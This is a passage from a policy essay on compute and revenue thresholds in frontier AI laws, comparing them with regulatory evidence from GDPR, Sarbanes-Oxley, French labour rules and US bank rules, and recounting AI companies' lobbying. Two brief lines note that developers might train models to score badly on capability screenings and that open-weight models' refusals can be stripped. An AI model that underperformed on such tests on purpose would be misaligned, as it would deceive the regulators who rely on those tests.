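DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough check on this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. V3 came out 21 months later and did better on standard tests with about a sixth of the computing, which implies that the computing needed fell nearly threefold a year. This compares only two models, and the tests measured general knowledge and mathematics rather than how dangerous the models are.

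Caputo (2025) worried in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a compute threshold might miss some gains in capability. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote in January 2025, when leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs and were getting better results from reasoning models such as o1. The European law counts the total computing used for training, and he doubted that this wording would cover the new source of capability unless regulators stretched it. He also expected many more companies to reach the frontier, where regulators used to watching a few famous ones might miss them. If Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is right, the leaders have kept scaling and reports of the end of large training runs were premature, but the problem with the law's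 wording remains.

### How low should the line be?

Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is far from today's frontier. Whether that makes it the wrong threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous.

Some dangers hardly depend on what other models can do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. A compute threshold meant for such dangers ought to fall over time, because building such a model takes less computing each year. Other dangers depend more on how a model compares with others. A model that finds flaws in software threatens a hospital less if the hospital's own engineers have a better one and have already fixed those flaws. A threshold meant only for dangers of that kind could rise as frontier models improve.

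Anthropic's low threshold makes most sense if the dangers are of the first kind, but in that case its money test could eventually exempt dangerous models. Suppose today's leading models, at 10²⁷ FLOP, are as dangerous as Amodei believes. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a developer could match them with 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four years. At the earlier chip prices, this would cost about $14 million, and nearly every company able to afford it would be exempt. The money test protects startups from Sacks's scenario by leaving their models untested, however capable they become.

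Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that the computing needed for dangerous models may fall over time and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The second half of its framework proposes defences against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", which would help against models that no threshold covers. If those defences worked, lawmakers could safely exempt more small developers.

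### Companies that adapt other people's models

Many firms never train a large model from scratch. They download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are publicly available, and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, for a particular job such as writing code or reading X-rays. Fine-tuning may cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. If the law counts the original developer's computing toward the firm's total, a firm that spent $50,000 on fine-tuning could cross a threshold meant for laboratories that spend $100 million.

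California's definition counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, but it does not clearly address developers who adapt someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer. As a general rule, a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $18 million at the earlier prices. Hardly any ordinary fine-tuner spends that much.

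Under Anthropic's framework, the financial test would exempt nearly all of these firms, except the most successful, no matter how the law counted their computing. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains models for it, announced more than $500 million in annualised revenue in June 2025, when it was an independent company less than four years old.

### Models that nobody can recall

Audits pose a greater risk to developers of large open-weight models than to fine-tuners. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes technology leaders fighting in Washington over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it, and open-weight developers spread it by releasing their models' weights.

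One argument that audits burden open-model developers most is that a developer that gives its model away usually earns less from it than one that charges for every use. Suppose two companies each spend $1.2 billion a year on AI, enough to meet Anthropic's spending test, but the closed one earns $2 billion and the open one $100 million. A $10 million audit would take 0.5 per cent of the closed company's revenue and 10 per cent of the open company's.

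The audit may also be harder for developers of open models to pass. Under the framework, the government could act if an evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe even after taking active safeguards into account. A closed developer can put a dangerous model behind filters, monitor how customers use it and close suspicious accounts. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with modest skill can remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor how people use it. The evaluator therefore has to judge an open model almost as if it had no safeguards, so it could fail the same standard that an equally capable closed model would pass.

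One of Anthropic's proposed remedies, in extreme cases, is to restrict access to a model already in use. A closed developer can do this quickly, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so a regulator that wants to prevent harm has to act before publication. Any testing delay would then fall mainly on open models, while closed developers could release theirs in stages and withdraw them if necessary.

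One duty, protecting model parameters from theft, would be lighter for a company that intends to publish them. It would need to protect them only until release, while a closed developer has to do so for as long as they are valuable.

None of this proves that the rules are unfair. The extra caution is appropriate because publication is irreversible, and would be even if no closed company gained. But closed companies plainly would gain. Open-weight models are often the cheapest alternative to what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and an American law would have little power over a developer in China that publishes its models online.

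Defenders can reply that models behind the frontier may need much lighter testing. If anyone can already download a model with certain abilities, publishing another with the same abilities adds little danger. A regulator could use a short set of tests on biology and hacking to compare a new open-weight model with those already available, and require a full audit only if the new one was clearly more capable. Most open-weight developers would pass quickly.

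This reply works for most developers of open models, but not for the one in the lead. An open model should be compared with other open models, because closed ones come with filters and monitoring. The best open-weight model could be a year behind Anthropic's and still give criminals abilities that no earlier open model gave them. Its developer would then need a full audit, and that developer is probably the one taking the most business from the closed companies.

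### What each remedy costs

Lawmakers have several ways to keep a threshold from becoming outdated. Each leaves developers with somewhat less certainty, allows some room for gaming, or gives officials more discretion.

| Remedy | Can a developer know in advance? | Easiest way to game it | Discretion it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute plus revenue or spending | Yes | Split the company or relabel its spending | Little |
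| Automatic indexing | Yes | Lobby over the formula | Little |
| Line relative to the largest model | Only once the regulator announces it | Understate computing | Some |
| Capability test | Not until the model exists | Make the model do badly on the test | A lot |
| Phased duties | Yes | Stop just below a step | Little |
| Expiry date | Only until that date | Lobby for a lapse | Little to officials, a lot to legislators |

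Combined tests are the simplest to apply because companies already keep accounts, but it matters a great deal whether the criteria are joined by "and" or "or". A June draft of the federal bill used revenue to decide which frontier developers it covered, with tiers starting at $50 million and $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A rich laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the July version because it put every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP in a bottom tier with reporting duties, whatever its revenue. Anthropic's "or" test goes further by applying full duties to a company that spends enough, even if it sells nothing.

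Indexing works well for thresholds set in money. Adjusting a $500 million threshold for inflation keeps it from falling in real terms, although AI companies' revenues grow much faster than prices do. Indexing compute is harder, because lawmakers first have to decide what the threshold is for. If it should follow the largest training runs, and those grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. If it should follow a fixed level of danger, and the compute needed to reach that level falls threefold a year, the threshold becomes 3.7 × 10²³, less than 1/1,700 of the first figure.

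A **relative line** might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far. With leading models at 10²⁷ FLOP, the line would now be at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would almost completely answer Sacks's objection. But a developer's duties would depend on its rivals' computing, which they rarely disclose, so a regulator would have to estimate the figure and announce it in advance. The rule would also not cover a dangerous model once its computing fell below a tenth of the largest model's. And if the leaders slowed down while others caught up, as Amodei wishes, more challengers would reach a tenth of the largest model's computing and lose their exemption.

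**Capability tests** measure what the public cares about, but using them as the threshold means that even developers the law would exempt have to test their models. A cheap screening test would reduce that burden. If every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP paid $200,000 for a screening, and one model in ten then needed the $10 million audit, the average cost would be $1.2 million. Officials would have to decide what score is too high. They would also need to keep some of the questions secret and change them often, because developers might train a model to do badly on the screening. The European law already works a little like this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities as well as presume danger from the computing used to train it. Caputo expected the computing threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite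 cutoff.

Phasing in duties as a company grows gives it less reason to stay below a threshold. If crossing $500 million in sales triggers a $10 million audit, a company that makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would give up as much as $20 million in sales to avoid it. If the duties instead came in five steps of $2 million each, the company would give up at most $4 million in sales to avoid any one step. Evidence from other industries is needed to tell whether firms really shrink to avoid rules. Phasing also carries a safety risk, because a developer whose model improves quickly may still be on the first step when the model becomes dangerous.

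An **expiry date** forces legislators to revisit the threshold. It also invites every company to lobby them again, and large companies are better at that than small ones. If the legislature deadlocks, the whole law could lapse, which would suit anyone who wanted no rules. A safer version would let only the threshold expire and name a default to replace it, so the duties continue.

The combined test and phased duties cost the least, and a legislature could adopt both at once. Only a capability test would do much to address small developers with dangerous models, and it would need a trusted party to run it.

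### Who may move the line

All of these remedies need correcting now and then. Arnold and Bernardo recommend in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers. Legislators have often been reluctant to allow such updates. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold first appeared as a stopgap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the commerce secretary was supposed to replace it with a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws have kept the threshold.

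An early version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns and asked the state's technology department to recommend changes each year. The legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. This protects companies from a zealous official, but it also makes it harder to exempt a startup that the old definition covers by accident.

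As a middle course, the July FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce make rules after publishing a proposal and considering public comments. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, calls this power narrow. Anthropic's June framework similarly recommended that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, universities and civil society, and with safeguards against too much discretion.

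Most of this appears to be missing from the October draft. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, described the draft's rulemaking powers as "almost nonexistent", in comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He could see a reason for the omission, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers. Cimino then answered four criticisms of the draft, which concerned pre-emption, the power to block models, the size of the harms covered and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but not the compute threshold. If the final bill fixed 10²⁵ FLOP in law and gave no agency the power to change it, a startup caught by an outdated threshold would have to wait for Congress to act, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI.

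## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated?

Governments have regulated other industries with rules that apply to nearly every firm and with rules that exempt small ones. If compliance costs favour large firms, a broad rule should help them take business from small ones. An exemption should prevent that, although some firms may stay small to keep it. Most of the evidence fits these predictions, but researchers often had no unregulated firms for comparison.

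### Europe's data protection law and the web's suppliers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, limits what firms may do with personal data. It covers almost any firm in the world, whatever its size, that handles data about people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide revenue.

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell their advertising, count their visitors and host their videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that appeared to be in France, and compared the weeks before and after the deadline. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to about 12.5.

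Smaller vendors lost the most. Johnson and his co-authors measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, on which ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17 per cent for web vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 per cent for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

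A week is too short for fixed compliance costs to close many companies, so they don't explain this well. The websites chose which vendors to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. A small vendor could therefore lose customers even if it complied fully and could easily afford to.

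By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its old level. Advertising, the largest category, had recovered only partly, with about 6 per cent fewer vendors per site and a concentration index about 6 per cent higher. Some smaller categories changed more, and the use of vendors that help sites comply with privacy law more than doubled. The rebound is hard to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years, and the law reached sites all over the world, so there was no clean control group to show how much vendor use would have grown anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The immediate drop is more convincing evidence of the law's effect, because about three quarters of it came within a couple of days of the deadline.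 But a concentration index of 171 is still very low, and it is based on how many websites each vendor served, not on revenue.

### Did the same law kill a third of all apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

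The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of all usage, so the missing new apps probably mattered more. Usage of each quarter's new apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the law would have discouraged mainly the bad ones, and usage would have fallen much less than the number of apps. So the apps that nobody launched might have been about as popular, on average, as those that were launched. Janßen and her co-authors estimate that in the long run the smaller choice of apps would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

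All of this depends on the law having caused the decline. Comparing European apps with apps from elsewhere doesn't settle whether it did, because both disappeared at similar rates. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, against 38 to 50 per cent in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected apps worldwide, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison, but the figures would also fit a cause unrelated to the law.

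Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed Google's first large removal of outdated apps as such a cause. The removal began after Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. On one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, more than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

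The Oxford critique is strong against the claim about a third of existing apps but weaker against the finding that fewer new apps appeared, because Janßen and her co-authors found that entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's removals could not have affected. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law very likely discouraged some new apps, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. The study also does not show whether large developers gained what small ones lost.

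### Fifty years of American regulation

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) tried to measure the effect of American regulation as a whole. Federal agencies usually estimate what a major rule will cost and say whether it applies to small firms. Singla collected these estimates for rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, and used machine learning to fill in costs and industries that were unclear in the agencies' documents. He then compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year as regulatory costs rose.

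When regulatory costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4 per cent at large workplaces and fell by 1.5 per cent at small ones. These effects are small, but Singla estimates that regulatory costs rose by almost $1 trillion a year between 1970 and 2018, and that the increase explains 31 to 37 per cent of the growth in large firms' market power. As a check, he repeated part of the analysis with rules that agencies had proposed but never adopted, and found no effect on concentration.

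Exemptions seem to have mattered too. In manufacturing, costs rose faster for small firms than for large ones, and the industry became more concentrated. In transport, costs stayed similar for both groups, and concentration hardly changed. In retail, small firms came to face lower costs than large ones, and concentration fell. Three industries can't prove much, especially since the concentration figures cover only listed companies, but this is the pattern defenders of tiered regimes would predict.

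The cost figures are the weak point. Agencies estimated costs before anyone had complied with the rules, and the software used to find those estimates was trained on only 400 rules. Singla also divides the cost of a rule equally among all the workplaces it covers, so a shop with five employees is assigned the same cost as a factory with a thousand. This makes regulation look more expensive per employee for small firms almost by definition, and it probably explains much of his finding that small firms paid $9,093 per employee on average while large firms paid $5,246. The estimate of 31 to 37 per cent is therefore best taken as a claim that regulation matters a good deal rather than a measurement.

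Singla also used software to judge whether companies supported or opposed proposed rules in their written comments to federal agencies. Large firms opposed rules 64.5 per cent of the time when the rules applied only to large firms, and supported them 81 per cent of the time when they also applied to small firms. So large companies seem to like rules that burden small competitors, as critics of AI regulation suspect. But tiered AI laws mostly spare small competitors, and large companies usually oppose such rules.

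### The $75 million exemption from Sarbanes-Oxley

After accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess the internal procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check them. The auditor's check resembles a safety audit of an AI developer.

Small companies complained about the cost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed Section 404 for most companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) of less than $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016).

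Official figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* show why small companies complained. The figures compare companies that had filed a report on their internal controls with those that had not.

| Company's market value | Median audit fees as share of 2004 revenue, no report filed | Same, report filed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $75m | 0.79% | 1.14% |
| $75m–$250m | 0.35% | 0.56% |
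| $250m–$500m | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| $500m–$700m | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| $700m–$1bn | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| Over $1bn | 0.07% | 0.13% |

Among the smallest companies, those that filed a report paid 0.35 percentage points more of their revenue in audit fees than those that did not. Among the largest, the difference was 0.06 points. A fixed cost would produce this pattern, though some of the difference may reflect which companies filed. Even so, the smallest companies paid only about 1 per cent of their revenue for the whole audit.

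The exemption also gave economists an unusually good comparison, because a company worth slightly more than $75 million should resemble one worth slightly less. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used this comparison to separate the effect of Section 404 from other events of those years. He found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously but, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. In an earlier version of the study, he reported that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance. His results apply mainly to companies near the $75 million threshold, and market value doesn't reflect benefits to people who don't own a company's shares. Iliev also suspected that some companies had manipulated their public float to stay exempt, which would make the two groups less alike.

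### How companies stayed under $75 million

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) examined how companies did this by comparing exempt companies with somewhat larger ones that had to comply. All were worth less than $150 million. The paper checked whether the differences between the two groups had changed since before the law.

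Exempt companies began investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and leaving fewer shares in the hands of outsiders. The SEC measured a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, only once a year, at the end of its second fiscal quarter, so a company could also qualify for the exemption by having a low share price that day. Exempt companies announced more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You) similarly found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value when it was measured.

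The exit rules gave companies even more reason to stay below the threshold. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed it became exempt from the full rules again only after its public float and revenue had both stayed below $25 million for two years, so one good year could bring a company under those rules for a long time.

Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or avoiding scrutiny of themselves. The larger companies are also an imperfect control group, because Section 404 changed their behaviour too. Since only several hundred companies were approaching the threshold, the loss to the economy may have been small even if all of them limited their growth.

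The exemption also cost investors money. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies failed to report or fix weak internal controls, which reduced their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Investors also took longer to discover that these companies were worth less, which delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. The delay partly transferred money from people who overpaid for shares to the people who sold them, so the $935 million shouldn't simply be added to the $719 million. The estimated $719 million loss alone is almost twice the saving in audit fees. That estimate depends on identifying companies that hid or missed their own problems, which is difficult.

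These studies show that the audit was proportionately more expensive for small companies, and that the exemption saved them money but led some to hold back their growth. None of the studies shows that large companies took business from small ones.

### France's fiftieth employee

French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council, sharing profits with staff and preparing a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effect of these duties in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using records of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

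"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates the cost of the duties that French firms take on when they reach 50 employees. There was no group of similar French firms without the threshold, so the paper compares the actual sizes of firms with a theoretical curve, in which there are slightly fewer firms of each size than of the size below. France had far more firms just below 50 employees than the curve predicts, and far fewer just above. From the size of this distortion, the paper estimates that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on wages.

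"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that the labour laws that apply to French firms with 50 or more employees cost the country 3.4 per cent of GDP. Most of that loss comes from the assumption that wages don't fall enough to offset the cost of the laws, which leaves some people unemployed. If wages could adjust fully, the loss would be 1.3 per cent. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu later found evidence that some firms near the threshold under-reported their headcount instead of staying small, which would make the real distortion smaller than it looks.

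In the model, workers lose the most from the French rules, large firms lose less, and small firms gain. In the short run, this is the opposite of entrenching large firms. They pay for duties that their smallest competitors avoid, and because the cost acts like a tax on wages, it rises as the firm grows. But the threshold may protect large firms from smaller competitors that might otherwise have grown.

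In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen followed French firms when demand for their products rose, which normally leads to more patents. Firms just below 50 employees, the threshold at which more regulations apply, responded less than others. They mainly gave up small improvements and were still willing to pursue radical inventions, perhaps because a big success makes the cost of crossing the threshold irrelevant. The estimated loss of innovation across the economy was between 5 and 6 per cent, though this figure depends on a model.

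### American banks and the $50 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, automatically applied stricter rules to American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital and more assets that they could sell quickly, and to undergo stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. The law also set lighter requirements that started at $10 billion in assets.

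Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks just below the Act's size thresholds with other banks, before and after the law, and found that those just below slowed their growth. The evidence at the upper threshold is thin because very few banks have nearly $50 billion in assets. But one of them, New York Community Bancorp, told investors for several years that it was managing its assets to stay below that threshold.

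In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion in assets. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve decide which of those rules to keep, and the Federal Reserve relaxed many of them. Mid-sized banks had argued that they were not dangerous enough to justify the cost of the rules. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had made this case to Congress in 2015.

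His bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. All three had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

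A Federal Reserve review led by its vice chair, Michael Barr, and published in April 2023 blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure mainly on the bank's managers, and then on the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had missed some problems and been slow to act on others. It also blamed the relaxed rules and a change in attitude at the Federal Reserve that had made supervisors less assertive. The review estimated that under the old rules the bank would have fallen about 9 per cent short of its liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. The bank had grown so quickly that its first stress test under the new rules wasn't due until 2024.

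This is decent evidence that the higher threshold removed a warning, but not that the old rules would have saved the bank. The stress tests of those years were mostly based on a recession with low interest rates, but rising rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank. If supervisors had seen a liquidity shortfall, they might have been slow to act on that too. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the changes at the Federal Reserve, disputed that they had contributed to the failure. In its preliminary review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, put more weight on the banks' risky strategies and on supervisors who had noticed problems without escalating them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, in its review of Signature Bank, blamed poor management and its own shortage of examiners.

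The episode did not help small banks either. Congress had raised the threshold partly to help mid-sized banks compete, but frightened customers moved deposits to the largest banks, and JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest, bought First Republic.

### Is the top tier a privilege or a burden?

Critics of AI rules sometimes suggest that companies benefit from being placed in the top tier, because it marks them as important and ties them to the government. Finance offers the best test of this idea, since Dodd-Frank also let a council of regulators designate insurers and other non-bank companies as systemically important, which put them under Federal Reserve supervision.

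The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued within a month, arguing among other things that stricter rules would put it at a disadvantage to other insurers. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation, partly because the council had refused to consider what it would cost MetLife. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 per cent that day, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, instead sold most of its business, and the council removed its designation in June 2016.

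These companies, and MetLife's shareholders, thought that designation was a burden. Some banks, by contrast, seem to have paid extra in earlier years to become too big to fail. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2013) studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight mergers that created banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Investors believed that the government would rescue a bank of that size, so they would lend to it at lower interest rates. The premium could also reflect other advantages of size, which are hard to separate from the value of an expected rescue.

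In 2014 the GAO used 42 statistical models to compare what large and small banks paid on their bonds, after allowing for differences in risk. All 42 showed that large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed that large banks paid more than small ones, though the GAO warned that the advantage could return in another crisis. The International Monetary Fund, using other methods, estimated also in 2014 that the expectation of a rescue was still worth up to $70 billion a year to large American banks.

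The two kinds of behaviour are consistent because firms were expected to be rescued on account of their size, while the extra duties came from the law. Before 2010, a bank could benefit from the expectation of a rescue without any designation. In March 2023, the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those far above the insurance limit, although the 2018 law had treated the bank as too small for the strictest rules. MetLife got the extra duties but little prospect of a rescue that it valued.

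Whether an AI company wants to be in the top tier therefore depends on what the government offers along with the duties. California's SB 53 offers nothing comparable to a rescue, so its top tier looks like a burden. That would change if a law protected audited developers from lawsuits, or if officials began to treat the companies in that tier as too important to the country to be allowed to fail.

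### What carries over to AI

All these studies except those on banking had thousands of firms or workplaces to examine. The United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers, too few for a graph of their sizes to show a meaningful gap above the threshold. A developer that stays just below it could be avoiding the law or could have had a disappointing year. Each exit also matters far more when there are so few companies. The departure of a million apps with few users changed little for most people, but the loss of one serious challenger could reduce the frontier market from five companies to four.

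Broad rules seem to have done the most damage in industries that were cheap to enter. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so a few thousand euros in legal fees may be enough to stop it. But training a model at California's compute threshold already costs so much that a $10 million audit adds little. Present AI thresholds are therefore unlikely to cause a wave of closures, but a law that reached developers whose models cost $100,000 to train would be much more likely to.

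The behaviour of the websites in 2018 applies better to AI, because it doesn't depend on what a vendor can afford. A bank that fears legal trouble may choose a model from Google or OpenAI over an equally safe one from a challenger that is exempt from the audit. The exemption would do little to change this, but clear rules on when a customer is liable for a model's faults might do more.

AI companies grow much faster than French manufacturers, so they are less likely to stay below a revenue threshold. Suppose a developer has $400 million in revenue and expects to triple it within a year. To stay below $500 million, it would have to give up $700 million in sales, which makes no sense if the aim is to avoid a $10 million audit. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, so if AI companies do cluster below a threshold, it will most likely be that one. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP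 could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, using about 6 per cent less compute and probably losing very little of the model's ability.

Duties can also arrive too late when a firm grows fast, as they did for Silicon Valley Bank. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that passes $500 million in January doesn't enter the upper tier until the following January. In 2019 France delayed many of its size-based duties until a firm had stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. A five-year delay gives a growing manufacturer time to adjust, but in AI it would exempt several generations of models.

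AI differs most from these industries in the kind of harm it could cause. When an exempt company's accounts were wrong, the people who lost money were mainly its own investors, who could have bought shares in a company with a full audit. A dangerous AI model could hurt people who had no dealings with its developer. That makes banking a closer comparison, and a reason not to raise thresholds only because mid-sized companies find the rules expensive. Even banking may understate the danger. In March 2023 regulators contained much of the panic over a weekend by guaranteeing deposits, but they would have no equivalent remedy if a model had already helped someone release a pathogen.

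## What have AI companies asked lawmakers for?

Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have repeatedly told lawmakers that AI needs regulation. When lawmakers drafted bills, most of those companies asked them to narrow the bills, drop them or leave the matter to Congress. Anthropic has supported more of the bills than its rivals have. But in October 2026 news emerged that it was circulating its own federal bill, and the angriest critics of that bill wanted it to be stricter.

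### Licences in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, backed the idea the same month. Amodei told senators that summer that the government should control how companies develop models and set up a system of tests and audits, according to The American Conservative. Google instead wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields.

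Stigler would have expected an incumbent to ask for the kind of licence Altman proposed. But in the European Union, which was much closer than Congress to passing a law, OpenAI asked for less regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought heavy duties. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved that month did not classify them that way.

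The two requests are compatible. Altman wanted licences for models above a certain capability level, and OpenAI could honestly think that GPT-3 was well below it. But an incumbent that wanted light rules for its current product and a barrier against future rivals would have made the same two requests. OpenAI's actions in 2023 are stronger evidence that it wanted light rules than that it wanted a barrier, because it lobbied on actual legislative text in Brussels, while the licence proposal never became a bill.

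Smaller developers lobbied in Brussels too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the startup Mistral. He pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the law, according to experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Other companies tried to raise the compute threshold or widen the exemption for open-source models. Yew and Judge point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that Google had asked for an open-source exemption as early as 2021 and that the final law contains one.

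### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most of them feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to want protection, but that reason is out of date now that Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models on a large scale. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good reason, and the cost of training at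 California's threshold supports it.

The interviewees named agenda-setting most often as a way for companies to gain influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes telling officials which dangers matter and publishing voluntary safety policies that later become the starting point for law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does, because then it spends little more while its competitors have to catch up. That would be entrenching capture through a fairly mild rule, and safety frameworks may be an example.

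These counts can't measure how much influence companies had. Interviewees were shown a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered, so the numbers partly reflect what was on the list. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of it through personal referrals. They also finished before the fight over California's first frontier bill had really begun. The United States had little AI policy at that point, and most interviewees did not think it had been captured.

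### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that such rules should be left to Congress. The venture capital firm a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed it, saying it would hurt startups and open-weight models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a challenger, supported it.

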